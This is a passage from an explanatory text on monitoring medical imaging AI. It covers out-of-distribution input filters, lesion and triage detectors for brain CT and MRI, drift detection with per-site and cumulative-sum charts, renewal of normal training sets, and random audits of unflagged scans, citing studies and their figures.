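Such rules fail when the stored information is wrong, as when a knee X-ray is labelled as a chest X-ray, or when somebody changes a label. At the Mayo Clinic, a changed description of one type of MRI scan stopped the hospital's software from sending those scans to an algorithm that maps nerve fibres. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitoring team noticed because the algorithm's weekly count of scans had dropped to zero.

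Catching a mislabelled file requires a filter that examines the image. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares two filters for software that reads fundus images, which are colour photographs of the retina. One filter calculates 39 hand-designed features, such as how round the visible area is and whether the corners are dark, and passes them to a collection of decision trees. The other is a pretrained ResNet-18. Across 61,143 images, both separated fundus from non-fundus images with an AUROC of 1.000.

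Both filters learned from labelled examples of foreign images, including brain MRI, chest X-rays, dental pictures and skin photographs. The result supports using a simple supervised filter against invalid inputs a hospital already knows about, but it is not evidence that the filter can detect unseen disease. A diseased retina usually still gives a round picture with dark corners, so this filter should let it through.

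The external test was also easier than its size suggests. Two of its four collections, the skin photographs and the bowel images, are also listed as training collections. Only 597 of its 15,234 images were fundus images, so a filter that rejected everything would have been 96% accurate. At full resolution, the decision trees ranked the external images almost perfectly but made about 180 errors at the fixed cut-off of 0.5. A hospital should therefore set the cut-off using its own images.

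The researchers, who work for the medical software company VUNO, recommend the hand-crafted features because they are faster. At the lowest resolution, the filter that uses them took 31 milliseconds per image and the network took 183, but 173 of the network's milliseconds were spent loading the image and the model. If a hospital keeps the network in memory, most of the filter's speed advantage should disappear.

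### Checking the whole scan before mapping lesions

A lesion detector needs its own input check because it relies on everything in the scan except the lesion being familiar. Suppose it marks every pixel whose reconstruction error is above 0.10. On a familiar scanner, healthy tissue has an error of about 0.03 and a lesion 0.15. If a new scanner makes all tissue brighter and adds 0.08 to the error, healthy tissue reaches 0.11 and the detector marks the whole brain.

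Heer and colleagues' model gave high errors even to tumour-free slices from a second source, a problem they call the "OOD blind spot". Turning the second source's slices upside down lowered the AUROC for identifying tumour slices from 0.74 to 0.59. Hospitals often try to remove scanner differences by matching each scan's brightness distribution to a reference scan's, but this raised the AUROC only from 0.72 to 0.74.

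Heer and colleagues propose checking the whole scan first and running the lesion detector only on scans that pass. Their best score for this check, called WAIC, uses several models trained on the same healthy scans. If p_k(x) is the density that model k gives to scan x, then

WAIC(x) = mean of log p_k(x) − variance of log p_k(x).

A low WAIC means that the models assign the scan a low average log density or that their log densities vary widely. If two models give log densities of −99 and −101, the mean is −100 and the variance is 1, so WAIC is −101. If they give −90 and −110, the mean is the same but the variance is 100, so WAIC falls to −200.

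WAIC separated slices of the second source from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for reconstruction error. However, its AUROC was higher for second-source slices that showed a tumour (0.98) than for those that did not (0.84). It also detected artificial lesions in otherwise familiar scans (0.81). The check would therefore reject some of the scans that the lesion detector is meant to find. A hospital that uses it should have a radiologist read the rejected scans promptly rather than treat them as technical faults.

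### Head CT scans from Glasgow hospitals

Most tests of lesion detectors use cleaned research datasets. Kascenas (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, instead worked with NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde on 16,559 head CT scans from 7,122 stroke patients.

Finding normal scans in the original set was difficult. A language-processing program searched the radiology reports and left 2,350 scans with no findings beyond those common in old age. Many of these were follow-ups whose reports mentioned only that nothing had changed since the previous scan, which might itself have shown a stroke. After removing the follow-ups and the scans with technical faults, Kascenas had 996 scans and used 804 of them for training, less than 5% of the original number.

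Kascenas trained two detectors on these scans. One was a denoising autoencoder, and the other tested whether each small region of the brain fitted its surroundings. A program converted their anomaly maps into boxes. A consultant radiologist and two senior trainees then reviewed the boxes on 100 new scans and, where they could, matched each correct box to a sentence in the radiology report.

At the most lenient threshold, the detectors found about 40% to 60% of the abnormal findings. A stricter threshold gave fewer false boxes but missed more findings. The F1 score summarises this trade-off as 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of boxes that are correct and R is the share of findings detected. The best F1 was 0.417 for the denoising autoencoder and 0.432 for the other detector. The clinicians' ratings varied by more than this difference, so neither detector was clearly better.

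Nobody could measure the true miss rate, because there was no complete list of the anomalies in each scan. The clinicians recorded a miss only if the report mentioned the finding, so an anomaly that both the radiologist and the detector overlooked did not count. The real share of anomalies found is therefore probably lower than 40% to 60%. The evaluation also did not test whether the boxes led to better or faster diagnoses.

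For the denoising autoencoder, the share of correct boxes fell at the strictest thresholds, so its highest-scoring boxes were not its most reliable. Its score mainly reflects how much a region's brightness differs from the reconstruction. A hospital should be careful about using such a score to decide which patients to see first.

### Sorting emergency head CT scans

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection*, tested a detector for this purpose. They trained a generative network on 34,085 normal head CT scans and scored each new scan by how much it differed from its closest normal reconstruction. The main test used 1,795 consecutive emergency patients at a second hospital, 197 of whom needed urgent or immediate treatment.

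The AUROC was 0.87 overall and 0.95 for the patients who needed immediate treatment. The detector missed 44 of the 197 emergencies (22.3%) and falsely flagged 305 of the other 1,598 patients (19.1%). It flagged 458 scans in all, a third of them correctly. For triage this may be acceptable, since a false alarm only changes the reading order.

The threshold did not transfer perfectly between hospitals. A stricter setting that caught 95% of emergencies in the tuning data caught 89% at the second hospital and raised false alarms on 37% of patients without emergencies.

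Two radiologists read all the scans in batches of about 23, with and without the detector's reordering, to estimate its effect on waiting times. With the detector, the median wait for emergencies fell from 422.5 to 70.5 seconds. The 44 missed emergencies waited a median of 71 seconds longer, and the non-emergency patients waited about 79 seconds longer.

An extra 71 seconds would rarely matter, but the simulated queue was short and no new patients joined it. In a busy department, newly flagged scans could keep moving ahead of an emergency the detector missed. A hospital could guard against this by setting a maximum wait for unflagged scans.

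The radiologists in the simulation had no clinical information about the patients, and the detector had neither earlier scans nor the patient's age. The detector could therefore flag an old stroke that doctors had already treated, or normal age-related brain shrinkage. The study measured reading times, so it cannot show whether faster reading improved treatment.

### Monitoring chest X-rays at two NHS trusts

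A feature-distance detector can also monitor the images sent to a diagnostic model over time. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried this on past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts, where two commercial products analysed the images. They extracted features with RAD-DINO, a pretrained X-ray network, reduced them to 27 numbers per image, and measured the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average.

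At the first trust, the detector flagged 78 of 898 X-rays. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had quality problems, most often a badly positioned patient, followed by implants or medical devices and by image artefacts. These flags are useful because staff can correct poor positioning.

The number of flags is a poor measure of how common the problems were, because the researchers derived the threshold from the 90th percentile of the distances, which largely fixed the share of flagged images at just under 10%. They had also chosen the X-rays partly to include enough images with artefacts. They give no figure for quality problems among the 820 unflagged X-rays, so the miss rate is unknown. They did not test any corrective action.

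The second trust provided no results for this part of the study because the monitoring platform deleted its raw data after 30 days and the researchers did not extract it in time. Before it starts monitoring, a hospital should decide how long to keep the records, because an investigation may begin months after the scans.

### Keeping a log and noticing drift

Drift is a change over time in the images, the patients or the model's results. To trace its cause, a hospital needs to record each anomaly score with the date, the site, the scanner and its settings, the patient's age and the versions of the detector and diagnostic model. If scores rise on one scanner after a software update but stay level on the others, the update is the likely cause. If scores rise on every scanner in the same week, the patients may have changed, and a radiologist should look at a sample of the flagged scans.

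Measurement changes can easily look like changes in patients. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services, which uses a model to predict hospital admissions. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in the results of a common blood test. The shift came from a new test kit that the laboratories had adopted in March, not from a change in patients' health.

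Cook and colleagues monitor 17 medical imaging algorithms and receive an alert when a scanner model is new or a setting is outside the familiar range. One algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept failing, but the failures looked different when staff examined them one at a time. A yearly review linked many of them to a new type of CT scanner, and then to the large images and thin slices it often produced. The team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began developing a model that could handle them.

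Each site needs its own chart of the flag rate. If ten hospitals of equal size each flag 5% of scans and the rate at one rises to 20%, the combined rate rises only to 6.5%, which is easy to overlook. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) reports that, in a simulation with breast cancer images, monitoring sites separately improved the F1 score for detecting drift by 1.4% to 10.3% over pooled monitoring.

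A cumulative sum chart can detect a small but lasting change. For example, a hospital with a usual flag rate of 5% might want to detect a rise to 10%. It keeps a running total that never falls below zero. Each flagged scan adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, and each unflagged scan adds ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.05. At a flag rate of 5% the total stays near zero, but at 10% it rises by about 4 over 200 scans. The hospital investigates when the total passes a limit, which it can choose by simulating a stable period. Luis and colleagues used such charts to monitor the two products' findings, adjusting for age and sex.

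Small samples and repeated tests cause false drift alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that the population stability index, a common measure of how far two distributions differ, raised frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples. A department with ten suitable scans a day would need almost three weeks to collect 200. Daily testing adds to the problem, because thirty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Stricter limits reduce this risk but make real drift harder to detect.

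### When drift does no harm

A real change in the images may leave the diagnostic model's accuracy untouched. The last layer of a classifier usually calculates its outputs z from the features h as

z = Wh + b,

where W and b are fixed after training. If a change δ in the features satisfies Wδ = 0, the outputs stay exactly the same. In the simplest case, the classifier uses only the first of two features, so a change in the second moves the image in feature space without affecting the diagnosis.

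Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, made changes of this kind to the features of two chest X-ray classifiers. An alarm based on features went off in all six tests, and one based on the classifiers' outputs went off in none. They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing their brightness. The feature alarm went off in 97% of these tests and the output alarm in 52%.

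Neither alarm is enough alone, because the change in the classifiers' average predicted probability best indicated how much worse their probability estimates became, while a feature-based measure best indicated the loss in AUROC. Both classifiers had failed the researchers' own accuracy standard for this dataset, so the experiment demonstrates a principle but is weak evidence about a working clinic. A sensible response to a feature alarm is to check the diagnoses on a small sample of recent scans before switching anything off.

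### Renewing the normal set

New scanners and procedures eventually make the old set of normal scans unrepresentative. The easiest way to renew the set is to add every scan the detector did not flag, but this would slowly make the detector worse. Missed anomalies would contaminate the set, and falsely flagged scans of healthy people would be left out, so the detector would keep flagging similar scans.

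Even a few abnormal images in the training data can make a detector much less accurate. When Kascenas let tumour slices make up 1% of the training data, average precision for finding tumours on brain MRI fell from 0.833 to 0.239 for the denoising autoencoder and from 0.814 to 0.657 for the detector that compares regions with their surroundings. These figures come from bright tumours in one dataset, and Kascenas warns that they may not hold in general. They are still a good reason to check new training scans carefully, especially for a denoising autoencoder.

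A safer method is to draw scans at random from each scanner and age group, both flagged and unflagged, and have a radiologist confirm which are normal. The radiologist should look at the images, because a report that mentions no findings may be incomplete. Waiting a few months before adding a scan also helps, because later scans of the same patient can reveal disease that was too early to see.

After an update, the hospital has to set the threshold again. Before the new version replaces the old one, both should score the same incoming scans, with staff seeing only the old version's flags. Kadoury and colleagues use this "silent mode" for diagnostic models before clinicians see any results. The hospital should also run both versions on a fixed collection of known anomalies to check whether the new version misses any that the old one flagged.

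### Auditing the scans that nobody flagged

Staff look at flagged scans, so they learn about false alarms much sooner than about misses. Kadoury and colleagues found that clinicians more often reviewed results that the software had flagged or that conflicted with other evidence. In one 13-week period, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports and approved of 78.1% of those. Because they chose which reports to rate, the approval figure is not an estimate of accuracy.

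Agreement between radiologists and software can also mislead. At one of the two NHS trusts, readers became more likely to accept the software's results over ten sessions. Luis and colleagues could not tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the software or had become less critical.

A random audit avoids this selection. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that software has classified as normal. The same audit would work for a detector that screens images before they reach a diagnostic model. For a triage detector, the hospital can use the ordinary radiology reports, since radiologists read every scan anyway.

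When anomalies are rare, a random audit needs to be large. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the detector left 9,415 unflagged and missed ten unfamiliar ones. An audit of 300 unflagged scans would most likely find none of the ten. An auditor who found none could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that at most about 1% of the unflagged scans, or about 94, were unfamiliar.

The hospital can find more misses with the same number of reviews by sampling more of the scans that score just below the threshold, where misses may be more common. If it reviews one in five of those and one in a hundred of the rest, each miss counts as five in the first group and a hundred in the second when estimating the total. The sample must still include low-scoring scans, because a blurred image or a lesion that the model reconstructs accurately can score well below the threshold. Later diagnoses can reveal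 misses outside the sample if the hospital has kept the original scores.
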